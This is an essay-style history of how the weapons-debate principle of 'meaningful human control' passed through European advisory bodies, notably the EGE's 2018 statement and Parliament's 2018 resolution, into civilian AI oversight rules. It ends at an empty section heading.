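# How European ethics and advisory bodies carried the language of human control from autonomous weapons into civilian AI law

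## Meaningful human control in the weapons debate, and the European bodies that took it up

Meaningful human control is the demand that people know enough about a weapon system, and keep enough power over it, to be responsible for the force it uses. Campaigners first made the demand in 2013 about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention (states dispute the exact definition). By 2018 European advisory and political bodies were repeating the phrase, sometimes in documents that also dealt with civilian artificial intelligence. In 2024 the European Union adopted its AI Act, which excludes military systems and requires human oversight of the civilian systems it classes as high-risk. People must be able to monitor these systems and to intervene in, override or stop them. The two demands sound alike, but it is harder to say whether the second came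 from the first.

### Control over individual attacks

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation named after the treaty provision that obliges states to review the legality of new weapons. Its press release *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013) announced the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots that April, along with a paper on contradictions in British policy. A defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, had just promised the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But according to the defence ministry's 2011 doctrine, it was "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports targets to a supervisor to one that fires based on its own sensors, and the second kind could be entirely legal.

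Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) concluded that "human control" alone promises very little, because some human always sets some parameters of a mission, and so even a fully autonomous weapon would meet that standard. The organisation therefore called for *meaningful* human control *over individual attacks*, though later users of the phrase often dropped the reference to attacks. It listed three requirements. The operator and the planners need information about the target area, the reason the system has proposed a particular object as a target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon. A human must start the attack by a positive action. And those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

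The insistence on individual attacks rests on a legal argument that Article 36 (2016) set out for diplomats in Geneva. The law of armed conflict addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", meaning people, who must judge in the circumstances of the moment whether the target is a military objective and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. If a machine may move from one target to the next for days, "an attack" could stretch until a single approval covers a whole operation, and nobody would be making legal judgements at the level where civilians get hurt. The paper adds that, as a rule of thumb, a larger area and a longer period of independent operation mean less control in environments of equal complexity.

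With sensor-fused munitions, which are already in service, a commander chooses the search area shortly before launch. The munition then strikes the first object its sensors match to a programmed profile, such as the heat of an engine, whether the engine belongs to a tank or a school bus. People control the strike only through the profile and the limits on where and when the munition operates. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memo to delegates, used the example to press states to explain how they control the weapons they already have. The memo also argued that having a person "in" or "on" the loop is not enough, since that person might press a fire button every time a light comes on.

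By 2016 the list of requirements had grown to four elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human judgement and action, with the possibility of timely intervention; and a framework of accountability. Transparency of the technology and the power to stop a running system, which were not on the April 2013 list, both have counterparts in the AI Act.

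The phrase "meaningful human control" was at first meant only for weapons. An endnote to the November 2013 memo limits the concern to "the weaponization of increasingly autonomous systems" and expressly sets civilian applications aside. Article 36 (2014) repeated the disclaimer. Later applications of the phrase to civilian software therefore went beyond the scope its inventors had set.

### A useful phrase without a definition

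The audience for these papers was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty forum in Geneva, which decides by consensus, so one state can block a result. The subject had first come up in the Human Rights Council. *Meaningful Human Control as an Exceptional Concept* (Kakko, 2022) describes how France led the move to the CCW, which turned a human rights topic into a security topic. The CCW's members agreed a mandate in 2013 and held informal expert meetings in each of the next three years (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). Attendance rose from 87 states to 94, according to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2016), written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

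The phrase caught on at the first meeting, in May 2014. Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland spoke strongly for human control over individual attacks, according to Article 36's *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW*. The chair's draft report noted that many speakers found the notion useful and that others wanted to study it further. France and the United States thought it premature to formulate a definition, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI.

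UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, gives several reasons for the undefined phrase's success in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014). Diplomats could use it without technical training. They also did not have to predict what machines would be able to do, because the phrase concerned what people must continue to do. UNIDIR also did not think a precise definition was strictly necessary, since the laws of war have long relied on terms such as "unnecessary suffering" without defining them. Article 36 acknowledged that "meaningful" marked a threshold that states still had to negotiate, and that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would have left the same question open.

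The phrase probably also appealed to governments because endorsing it did not commit them to a ban. By April 2016 only fourteen states wanted one, by Wareham's count. At that month's meeting the Netherlands announced that it would not support deploying weapons without meaningful human control, but that it could not support a moratorium either. Article 36 itself wanted both the principle and a prohibition, but governments could adopt the principle alone, and a European committee could later do the same.

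This openness made the phrase ambiguous. UNIDIR observed as early as 2014 that people were using it without saying what should be controlled: the weapon system, its critical functions (selecting a target and attacking it), or each attack. Human Rights Watch (2016) chose the critical functions. If the object of control is left out, the phrase no longer refers to weapons and can apply equally well to a car or a diagnostic tool. In winter 2024, *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare*, from the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, reported that the phrase had spread to discussions of self-driving cars and of AI in medicine.

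Some objections went beyond vagueness. Paul Scharre, an American analyst of autonomous weapons, pointed out that many existing and uncontroversial weapons would fail one set of minimum standards proposed at the 2014 meeting. The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", a formula from its own 2012 directive. Project Ploughshares attributes American resistance to a fear that existing systems would be scrutinized and that human checks would slow down fast ones. Heather Roff, who had developed the key elements with Richard Moyes of Article 36, later complained that "meaningful human control" had come to mean a kind of physical control that nobody expects over weapons in general. As a result, she argued, an older and more harmful weapon can look preferable merely because a human pushes the button. Her criticism seems fair when applied to how people came to use the phrase,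 but it has less force against the 2016 elements, which placed much of the control in design, information and institutions.

To reach consensus, the 2016 meeting settled on "appropriate human involvement", which its chair, the German ambassador Michael Biontino, presented as bringing the campaigners' phrase and the American one closer together. A formal Group of Governmental Experts took over in November 2017 and agreed at its first session that humanitarian law applies fully to such weapons, as Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting* reports. During the group's 2018 sessions, its chair collected the competing terms into a grid, which Kakko reproduces. Delegates could combine "maintaining" or "ensuring" with "meaningful", "appropriate" or "sufficient", and then with human "control", "judgment", "supervision" or "involvement".

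The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists ten possible guiding principles that states agreed on. Under these principles, humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command and control. Another principle protects peaceful uses of autonomous technology from any measures the CCW might take. The agreed part of the report never uses the phrase "meaningful human control", and it mentions "human control" only when describing what some delegations had proposed. In a separate summary, issued on his own responsibility, the chair wrote that delegations generally viewed human control as a core concept.

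Two European bodies endorsed meaningful human control in 2018, the year in which states in Geneva could not agree to include the phrase in an agreed CCW text. The two bodies therefore cannot have copied it from one. If they took it from the weapons debate, they took it from campaigners, individual governments or the experts around the talks. The European Union's delegation attended the talks and spoke in the opening debate that April.

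On 21 November 2026, the CCW's 128 member states, meeting in Geneva, still failed to agree to negotiate a treaty and gave the expert group two more years, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports, while the Red Cross repeated its call for "meaningful human control". Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia would not accept the verb "negotiate", so the group is to "elaborate" an instrument whose legal force is undecided.

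### Four European bodies and their powers

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE) is an independent panel that advises the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission's president appoints the group's members. The group's opinions and statements are not binding, even on the Commission. In March 2018 it published a statement on AI and "autonomous" systems that applied meaningful human control well beyond weapons.

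The elected European Parliament adopts both non-binding resolutions and laws. A resolution, such as the one on autonomous weapons from September 2018, states a position or asks for a law but creates no legal duty. When the Commission proposes a law, the Parliament amends and adopts it jointly with the Council, where the member governments sit. They adopted the AI Act this way. The Parliament can therefore reuse wording from a resolution years later in an amendment with legal effect, though it is not obliged to.

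The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) is an advisory assembly of employers, workers and civil society groups. National governments propose its members and the Council appoints them. The EU's institutions must consult it on many subjects but don't have to follow its advice. The EESC published an opinion on AI in May 2017, ten months before the EGE's statement.

In June 2018 the Commission appointed the 52 members of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (HLEG), drawn from companies, universities and civil society. They wrote ethics guidelines, published in April 2019, and policy recommendations, which followed in June. The guidelines were voluntary for companies. The group had influence because the Commission, which alone could propose the law, had asked for its advice.

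| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2013 | Article 36 calls for meaningful human control over individual attacks |
| May 2014 | CCW states hold their first informal meeting on autonomous weapons |
| February 2017 | The Parliament adopts a resolution on civil law rules for robots |
| May 2017 | The EESC adopts its opinion on AI |
| November 2017 | The CCW's formal expert group meets for the first time |
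| March 2018 | The EGE publishes its statement |
| June 2018 | The Commission appoints the HLEG |
| August 2018 | The CCW's expert group agrees on ten possible guiding principles |
| September 2018 | The Parliament adopts its resolution on autonomous weapons |
| April 2019 | The HLEG publishes its ethics guidelines |
| October 2020 | The Parliament asks the Commission for a law on the ethics of AI |
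| January 2021 | The Parliament adopts a resolution on military and civilian AI in international law |
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 2024 | The Parliament and the Council adopt the AI Act, which enters into force in August |

### Evidence of borrowing

A sequence of dates proves no descent. Better evidence exists, in several grades, and the weapons debate itself supplies examples of each.

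Identical wording is the strongest evidence of borrowing, provided the words are distinctive. In April 2016 Pakistan told the CCW that meaningful human control "provides an approach to the weaponization of increasingly autonomous technologies" but no answer to the technological, legal and moral requirements. UNIDIR had published almost the same sentence two years before. Wareham's account of the speech doesn't mention any acknowledgement of UNIDIR, but two drafters are very unlikely to have written that sentence independently.

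An explicit citation is the next strongest evidence, slightly weaker than shared wording because a drafter may cite a source for one point and take the disputed idea from somewhere else. UNIDIR credits the phrase "meaningful human control" to Article 36 and cites the April 2013 paper in a footnote, which shows that its staff had read it.

The language of human control could also have spread through personal contact. Moyes of Article 36 prepared comments for the 2016 meeting, so the delegates had the opportunity to hear the argument from its source. There was a similar opportunity where one person sat on two bodies or where minutes record a presentation, but none of this evidence shows that anyone took that opportunity.

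Declared support for a ban on autonomous weapons is even weaker evidence. It shows that a body had heard of the campaign and sympathised with it, but not where that body found its rules for civilian software.

Similar wording alone is the weakest evidence of influence, because the vocabulary is so ordinary. In Berlin in 2010, a group of experts warned of "the loss of human control" over lethal force, and the Pentagon used "human control" in its 2012 directive, both before Article 36 added the word "meaningful". In the British case, Lord Astor's promise closely resembles the campaigners' demand, but the promise came first, and the campaigners built on it. Anyone comparing the two phrases without their dates could easily conclude that the promise came from the demand. Published dates are not always right either, since Kakko places the origin of "meaningful human control" in 2014, a year late.

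Similar problems also produce similar rules. People who build dangerous machines want someone to be able to stop the machines, and people subject to automated decisions want someone to appeal to. European machinery and data protection law dealt with both before the AI Act. The EU's chosen word, "oversight", also appears in the chair's 2018 summary from Geneva, which refers to "human control, supervision, oversight or judgement" in the use of force. But "oversight" is a common word in drafting, and without a citation, a shared author or more distinctive wording beside it, its appearance in both places is almost no evidence of a link.

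## The European Group on Ethics' 2018 statement

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies published its twenty-page *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* on 9 March 2018. The statement discusses self-driving cars, weapons, trading software, medical diagnosis and chatbots together. It ends with nine principles, which the group offered as a first step towards ethical guidelines and possibly legislation. All fifteen members adopted the text. Jeroen van den Hoven, a professor of ethics and technology at Delft University of Technology, was the rapporteur, in charge of the draft. The group took the idea of meaningful human control from the weapons debate, citing Article 36 in a footnote. Its reasons for applying the idea to the other technologies are harder to follow, because the steps of the argument are several pages apart and the statement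 stops using the phrase before it reaches the principles.

### From autonomy to control

The EGE puts "autonomous" in quotation marks throughout. It explains that in philosophy, autonomy means the capacity of persons to choose their own norms and goals, which requires self-awareness and a grasp of reasons and values. The group says only human beings have this capacity, so the word is "somewhat of a misnomer" for machines, however little supervision they need. This definition alone does not resolve questions about weapons, since a weapon can select and attack targets unaided whether or not it chooses its own norms. The group uses the definition to argue that machines, because they lack moral autonomy, cannot have the moral standing of persons.

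The group then turns to responsibility, which it takes to include causing an outcome, accounting for it, paying for the damage, deserving praise or blame, and having the duties of a role. It claims that people cannot shift responsibility to technology in any of these senses. That seems too strong for causing an outcome, since machines do cause things, but it is plausible for the rest.

According to the EGE, there seems to be a broad consensus in debates on autonomous weapons and autonomous vehicles that meaningful human control "is essential for moral responsibility". The group adds that the principle was first suggested for future weapon systems.

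If responsibility can never pass to a machine, people bear it whether or not they are in control, so it is unclear why control should be essential. The argument needs another premise, that blaming people for what they could not influence is unfair. The group comes close to stating this in its opening questions, where it asks whether humans will serve as "moral 'crumple zones'", put next to a machine only to absorb liability. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) state it outright in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, where they write that holding people responsible without real control may be "not only morally unfair but also difficult to enforce in tribunals". With this premise added, the argument applies to any machine whose behaviour somebody has to answer for, not only to weapons.

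Wareham records that a speaker for UNESCO's ethics commission had already made parts of the argument in Geneva in November 2017, telling the CCW's expert group that nobody can delegate to a machine the moral responsibility for taking a life, because this would violate human dignity. In August 2018, after the EGE had published, the CCW's experts agreed on a principle against anthropomorphizing the technology as well as their principle about accountability, according to the United Nations report. These ideas are so common in philosophy that the overlap doesn't show who borrowed from whom.

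### One sentence in two texts

The rapporteur's own work is better evidence of borrowing. Van den Hoven and his Delft colleague Filippo Santoni de Sio published their article on 28 February 2018, nine days before the EGE's statement. They define meaningful human control for weapons as the principle that "humans not computers and their algorithms should ultimately remain in control of", and so morally responsible for, "relevant decisions about (lethal) military operations". The EGE's version is that "humans - and not computers and their algorithms - should ultimately remain in control", and so be morally responsible. The sentence is the same except that the EGE's version omits military operations and doesn't specify what else humans should control.

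Both texts credit Article 36, and the Delft bibliography identifies the source as a 2015 paper, *Killing by Machine*. The distinctive wording, the citation and the shared author make it about as certain as documents can that this sentence came from the weapons debate. TU Delft's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a news item published three days after the statement, calls van den Hoven the statement's "sole rapporteur". He did not write it alone, however, and it expresses the group's collective opinion.

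The two texts differ on how far the idea had already spread. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that people had so far used the concept "almost exclusively" in political discussions about banning autonomous weapons, and they present its extension to cars as their own proposal. Nine days later the EGE reported an apparent consensus that also covered vehicles, but gave no source for that part. There had been some discussion of vehicles, since the article cites a 2016 white paper on self-driving cars that Santoni de Sio wrote for the Dutch infrastructure ministry, but the reported consensus seems to reflect what the Delft school hoped for more than the state of the debate.

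### Weapons and civilian software

The EGE also offers a technical reason for treating the two fields together. Autonomous weapons may carry a lethal payload, it writes, but in their software "they are not very different from" civilian systems. The EGE gives no example, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do. They describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without error, but researchers found that it was relying on snow in the background. They add that military image recognition has allegedly made the same kind of mistake, with enemy tanks photographed under clouds and friendly ones under clear skies.

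Machine learning can fail in the same way in both fields, but that doesn't mean both need the same rule. Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS finalises report* records that the CCW's expert group had recognised the dual nature of the technology in November 2017 and drawn nearly the opposite conclusion, that its work should not hamper civilian research and use. Article 36's demand also rested on the law of armed conflict, which requires a human judgement about each attack, and chatbots and trading programs don't carry out attacks.

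The Delft article makes a stronger argument, that human control is worth protecting wherever basic rights are at stake, because transport accidents, healthcare and the abuse of personal data "may affect people's life as much as military operations do". This reasoning would justify strict control over a surgical robot and much less over a program that recommends music. The EGE did not make this distinction, and its principles apply equally to all "autonomous" technologies.

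### Where the phrase stops

The EGE uses "meaningful human control" in the statement's passages on responsibility, weapons and the Geneva talks, but not in any of the nine principles. It uses other words when discussing civilian life.

The group derives from human dignity a demand for "meaningful human intervention and participation" wherever a decision affects people or their surroundings. It accepts that a factory may automate the handling of objects, but considers it unethical to decide about people in the same way. The wording keeps "meaningful" from the weapons debate and replaces "control" with "intervention and participation". In Article 36's proposal, the human in control is the attacker and the person under attack has no say, whereas the EGE's formula seems to include the people about whom a machine decides. "Participation" would make no sense for a target, and the formula is closer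 to the appeal against automated decisions in data protection law. The group cites no source for the formula.

The principle of autonomy is closer to the weapons debate. The EGE writes that human freedom "translates into human responsibility and thus control over and knowledge about" these systems. It says the systems must be transparent and predictable, because otherwise users could not "intervene or terminate them" when they consider this morally required. Much of this matches the four elements that Heather Roff and Richard Moyes proposed for weapons in 2016.

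| Elements proposed for weapons, 2016 | The EGE's principle of autonomy, 2018 |
|---|---|
| Predictable, reliable and transparent technology | Transparency and predictability |
| Accurate information for the user | Knowledge about the system |
| Timely human judgement and action, with the possibility of intervention | The user's ability to intervene in the system or terminate it |
| A framework of accountability | Human responsibility |

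Van den Hoven knew the 2016 paper, since his article with Santoni de Sio cites it. The EGE likely borrowed the wording from that paper, but this is not established, because the words are ordinary and the EGE gives no reference for this principle.

The group left out the duties of a weapon's operator, who must judge the target, the area and the expected harm, and must stop the weapon if the law requires it. The EGE's user needs no particular knowledge of the situation and stops the system for reasons of conscience. The principle also protects people's ability to choose "whether, when and how to delegate" decisions to a machine. They may therefore choose to delegate everything, which Article 36 wanted to forbid for attacks.

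### A quotation from a report on policing

In its survey of other initiatives, the EGE writes that a majority of the CCW's parties had endorsed the principle of meaningful human control. Citing "General Assembly UN, 2016", it quotes them as stating that "Autonomous Weapons Systems that require no meaningful human control should be prohibited", but the parties had not stated this.

The sentence the EGE quotes comes from *Joint report of the Special Rapporteur on the rights to freedom*, in which Kiai and Heyns (2016) advised governments on the proper management of assemblies such as demonstrations. Maina Kiai was the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of assembly and Christof Heyns its special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. The UN Human Rights Council had asked them for practical recommendations, and they delivered the report, A/HRC/31/66, in February 2016. In the chapter on the use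 of force by police, they recommend that officers never use automatic firearms at assemblies. The next recommendation, paragraph 67(f), begins with the sentence in question, which the EGE quotes word for word apart from capital letters. The EGE omits the warning that follows, that remotely controlled force requires "the greatest caution". They explain in an earlier paragraph that remote-controlled weapons for policing crowds were becoming available, and that officers must "remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force".

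The recommendation was the two rapporteurs' own. They had consulted governments, and 54 states attended the last consultation, but attending did not amount to endorsing the sentence. The wrong citation probably comes from the cover page, which bears the words "General Assembly" because the Human Rights Council reports to that body. Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *UN rapporteurs call for ban*, a post from the day the two men presented their report, may explain the confusion with the CCW. It quotes the sentence and then announces that Heyns will address the CCW's meeting in April. A drafter could easily have merged the two, though this is a guess. No General Assembly resolution can have been the source. The Assembly's disarmament committee adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons for the fourth year in a row in October 2026, so the first of the series dates from 2023, five years after the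 statement.

By March 2018, the CCW's states had agreed to keep discussing autonomous weapons. They set up the expert group in December 2016. A year later, the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2017) noted the group's first report, welcomed its conclusions and gave it ten more days of meetings in 2018. The group had reaffirmed humanitarian law and concluded that states remain responsible for the weapons they deploy. According to SIPRI, the convention had 125 parties at the time, and they made "no substantive decisions" on autonomous weapons in 2017.

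Wareham counted only 22 states that supported a ban, including Egypt, which had signed the convention but not become a party to it. Britain, Israel, Russia, Turkey and the United States opposed a ban. France and Germany considered one premature and, with the EU delegation's support, proposed a non-binding declaration and a code of conduct. The EU's diplomats were therefore backing a much weaker position than the one the Commission's ethics advisers attributed to most of the world.

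The EGE could have reported real majorities. In November 2017, the *CCW Report* from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament project that monitors the talks, found that every participating state considered some degree of human control necessary, though they disagreed about what kind and over which functions. Most also preferred a legally binding instrument, but only about 20 wanted it to be a prohibition. A month after the EGE's statement, Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Meaningful Human Control, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2018) found that virtually all states favoured keeping human control over the use of force, though most did not use the word "meaningful". A report that a majority of the CCW's parties saw the need for a new treaty came only in July 2021, in *Areas of Alignment* (2021) by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic (IHRC).

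The rapporteur had access to the correct information, because his article with Santoni de Sio quotes a Human Rights Watch overview reporting that nine states had called for a ban by November 2015 and that "not all states embraced the concept of meaningful human control". The mistake exaggerates the authority of the phrase, though it doesn't weaken the EGE's ethical argument, which doesn't depend on majority support. Officials in Brussels who trusted the statement would have thought that meaningful human control was an established principle of arms diplomacy, ready for use elsewhere, when states had not yet accepted it even for weapons.

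### Tracking and tracing

The EGE acknowledged that more work was needed on what meaningful human control means and how to put it into practice. Its rapporteur, van den Hoven, already had an answer in an article he wrote with Santoni de Sio, but the statement does not include it. According to the article's note on contributions, van den Hoven first conceived the approach and wrote the section on tracking and part of the section on tracing, while Santoni de Sio developed the concept and led the writing.

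Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of moral responsibility published by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza in 1998. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons in a wide enough range of circumstances and is their own. Someone with agoraphobia who sees a person in need on the street and recognises the duty to help, but cannot go out, fails the first requirement, while a victim of brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine, its operators and the institutions around it as part of the mechanism through which people act, and they turn each requirement into a condition for the whole system.

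**Tracking** means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The authors define this with a tool from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let P be a fact that matters morally, for example that children are present at a target. A system tracks P if two conditional statements hold:

1. If P were true, the system would register P.
2. If P were false, the system would not register P.

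These statements are about what would happen, so a good record is not enough. The program that recognised wolves by the snow had an excellent record, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The system must also track people's reasons, so its behaviour would have to change if the humans concerned had different moral reasons for acting, or if the facts changed those reasons.

**Tracing** means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for it. The name comes from cases such as drunk driving, where the driver was in no state to act responsibly when they crashed, but their responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

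Sensor-fused munitions, an example used by Article 36, strike whatever matches a programmed profile. Such a munition would hit a school bus as readily as a tank, so by itself it fails to track the reason that matters most. But the theory also takes the surroundings into account, so a car that cannot cope with cyclists may still be under control if it drives in a lane they cannot enter. Similarly, a commander who releases the munition over an area containing only enemy armour could satisfy the tracking condition, as long as no one else enters.

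To satisfy tracing, the commander would have to know what the munition can mistake for a tank and accept the blame for a mistake. The article describes a case in which nobody meets both requirements. The programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible. The commanders accept responsibility but, for lack of training, overestimate the weapon. An order making the commander formally responsible would not satisfy tracing, because the commander would still overestimate the weapon.

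One civilian example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, a chapter that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven co-wrote, recall that the car did not brake in time and the operator on board did not intervene. Tracking failed because the car did not act on the overriding reason everybody involved had not to hit a pedestrian. The operator's job was to watch the road, but that is not enough for tracing. According to Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, the responsible person must have the physical and mental training for the role, and the system must make it technically feasible to act on the responsibility. The court found only the operator liable, although American safety investigators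 also blamed the company's poor safety culture, so the operator looks rather like the crumple zone that the EGE had worried about.

The campaigners at Article 36 wanted a human decision about each attack, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that control does not require a person close to the action in time or space. They allow that highly autonomous weapons could one day be under meaningful human control. They doubt that existing ones are, because a robot on a battlefield cannot reliably tell which civilians have taken up arms. They also accept that a system under meaningful human control can do wrong. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both of the theory's conditions, and is guilty for that reason.

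### Objections and later work

The most persistent criticism is that the theory does not settle whose reasons the system should track. The omission is deliberate. The reasons must be human, but they may be those of designers, legislators or operators, depending on the setting, and choosing among them is a moral decision. This gives engineers little to build on. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the Red Cross committee's blog that August, made a similar criticism of the whole debate, that abstract concepts are of little use if they ignore the operational context. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, agreed that the theory's two conditions were only high-level requirements and set out to derive properties that developers could work with.

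Research on cars has gone furthest in classifying the reasons. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024), a study of Tesla users, distinguishes moral reasons such as obeying traffic rules, strategic ones such as getting home, tactical ones such as overtaking, and operational ones such as steering. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arranged reasons by their distance from the action. They proposed, in Kozlovski's summary, that the system follow the closest reason that does not conflict with a more distant one. In their example, Lucy is on her way home and wants to drive her automated car herself, and the car lets her. When she fails to slow down for an obstacle, the car takes back control because her wish to drive has come into conflict with safety, a more distant reason.

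By September 2026 this distinction had been applied to AI agents. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent can follow a person's immediate intentions perfectly, such as by sending a draft or scheduling a meeting, and still fail to serve the person's longer-term aims.

A related dispute is over whether a system should respond to its user's bad reasons. Herman Veluwenkamp argues that it should track only normative reasons, those that count in favour of an action, and ignore those that merely motivate its user. A car would then ignore a passenger's wish to run over a neighbour's flower bed. Kozlovski replies with the case of a gambling addict who tells an automated car to drive to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but it is far from clear that the car should refuse. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose that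 designers define in advance which moral questions the system should handle, so that a car stays off lawns but does not refuse destinations on moral grounds. That seems sensible, and it moves much of the control from the user to the designer.

Kozlovski's own, more fundamental objection is that the reasons for two options often show neither that one is better nor that they are exactly equal, as when someone must choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Even if a system tracks every relevant reason perfectly, those reasons do not determine which option it should pick, and if it picks one anyway, the humans' reasons do not explain the choice. Giving each reason a numerical weight would remove the problem only by assuming that all reasons fit on one scale. The objection weakens the theory little where a pedestrian is in the road or children are at the target, since the reasons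 are clear. It matters more for software that ranks job applicants or recommends treatments, uses to which the EGE's statement helped to extend the idea.

*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts the two conditions to scientific research, finds the original account unclear on whether control comes in degrees. It adds that a drone or a tank has sharper boundaries than a scientific project. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* treats tracking as a matter of degree, and the 2018 article refers to "sufficient" responsiveness, so a graded reading seems better. In medicine, the literature review *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* found tracing in 17 of the publications it examined and tracking in 12, but no consistent view of which conditions are essential.

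Abbink and colleagues concede that what meaningful human control requires "remains an open question". They also warn against overrating such control, since a self-driving car cannot be drunk and more independence can make a system safer. They distinguish two purposes that the EGE had treated as one: letting people prevent a machine's mistakes, and making sure that somebody can fairly be held responsible for them afterwards. Letting users "intervene or terminate", as the EGE wanted, serves the first purpose, while tracing serves both. Abbink and colleagues identify prevention as the main goal of human oversight in the draft AI Act of 2021.

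## The Parliament's 2018 resolution on autonomous weapons and the Defence Fund rule

On 12 September 2018, six months after the EGE's statement, the European Parliament adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions. Members demanded meaningful human control over the critical functions of weapons, and negotiations on a treaty banning weapons that lacked it. The resolution was not binding on governments, but in 2021 the phrase "meaningful human control" entered binding EU law in a rule on which weapons projects can receive EU money.

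### From armed drones to autonomous weapons

The Parliament had already asked for a ban in a resolution on armed drones, which passed by 534 votes to 49 on 27 February 2014. Stop Killer Robots' *Heed the European Parliament's Call* (2018) recounts that the members wanted to prohibit "fully autonomous weapons which enable strikes to be carried out without human intervention". Article 36 had by then been calling for "meaningful human control" for almost a year, but the members did not use that phrase in this demand. Their wording was also open to the objection Article 36 had raised against plain "human control", that a person always intervenes at some point, if only to launch the weapon.

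On 5 July 2018 the Parliament called for a ban on "weapon systems that lack human control over the use of force". The vote was 390 to 103, with 110 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Parliamentary actions in Europe*. The September resolution added the word "meaningful" and used it to define the weapons. The official summary, the European Parliament's *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018), defines lethal autonomous weapon systems as those "without meaningful human control over the critical functions of selecting and attacking" individual targets.

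The scope of the proposed ban therefore depends on what counts as meaningful control, and the summary gives no test for it. The members described weapons ranging from missiles capable of selective targeting to learning machines that decide whom, when and where to fight. They also stated that EU forces operated no weapons of this kind at the time. Missiles that select their own targets already existed, so the statement is true only if EU forces had none, or if choosing an area and a target profile before launch counts as meaningful control. The second reading would exempt much of what worried the campaigners.

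### Two drafts and a compromise

Six political groups tabled the resolution together, from the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) to the Greens and the left. Several had first tabled their own motions. Some of the resolution's wording can be traced to the Greens' and the EPP's motions, both dated 5 September 2018.

The initiative came from the Greens. In their motion, *Resolutie van het Europees Parlement over autonome wapensystemen*, Bütikofer, Valero and colleagues (2018) asked the EU's governments for an urgent common position that would secure human control over critical functions, and for an international ban. In a passage on ethical and legal questions, the Dutch version of the motion uses *menselijke tussenkomst* ("human intervention") where the adopted English text uses "human control". Differences in wording between European documents may therefore come from translation.

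The EPP's *Motion for a resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (Gahler, Preda and colleagues, 2018) was much more cautious. It would have defined a weapon as autonomous only if its makers specifically designed it to modify its own logic, disregard its original tasking and change its rules of engagement without human interaction. A ban based on this definition would have prohibited almost nothing, because hardly any army would order a weapon that disregards its tasking. The EPP members also warned that "too many self-imposed restrictions" could cost Europe its technological edge if other powers did not accept similar rules.

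The EPP members tried to define "meaningful", which the Greens had not. Control would be meaningful if the operator could change the weapon's task or "terminate an engagement" to keep within humanitarian law. An engineer could test a weapon against that standard, but the machine could still select the target and start the attack on its own, provided someone could call the attack off. The definition resembles the EGE's demand that users be able to "intervene or terminate", but the EPP members did not cite the EGE, and the words are ordinary enough that the resemblance may be a coincidence.

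The Greens' position largely prevailed in the joint text. The members asked for a common position before the CCW's meeting in November 2018, and for "international negotiations on a legally binding instrument" prohibiting the weapons. Conn (2018), in *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots*, quotes a further demand for control over the critical functions "including during deployment", so good programming in advance would not be enough.

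More important for the later history of civilian AI, the EPP's members had written that "human involvement and oversight" is central to lethal decisions, because humans remain accountable for life and death. The joint resolution repeats the first part almost word for word. The Parliament was thus already using the terms control, oversight and accountability together when it discussed weapons in 2018. The HLEG endorsed the resolution the following year, so its members could have encountered the word "oversight" there, but they could also have encountered it in many other places.

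### The works the Parliament cited

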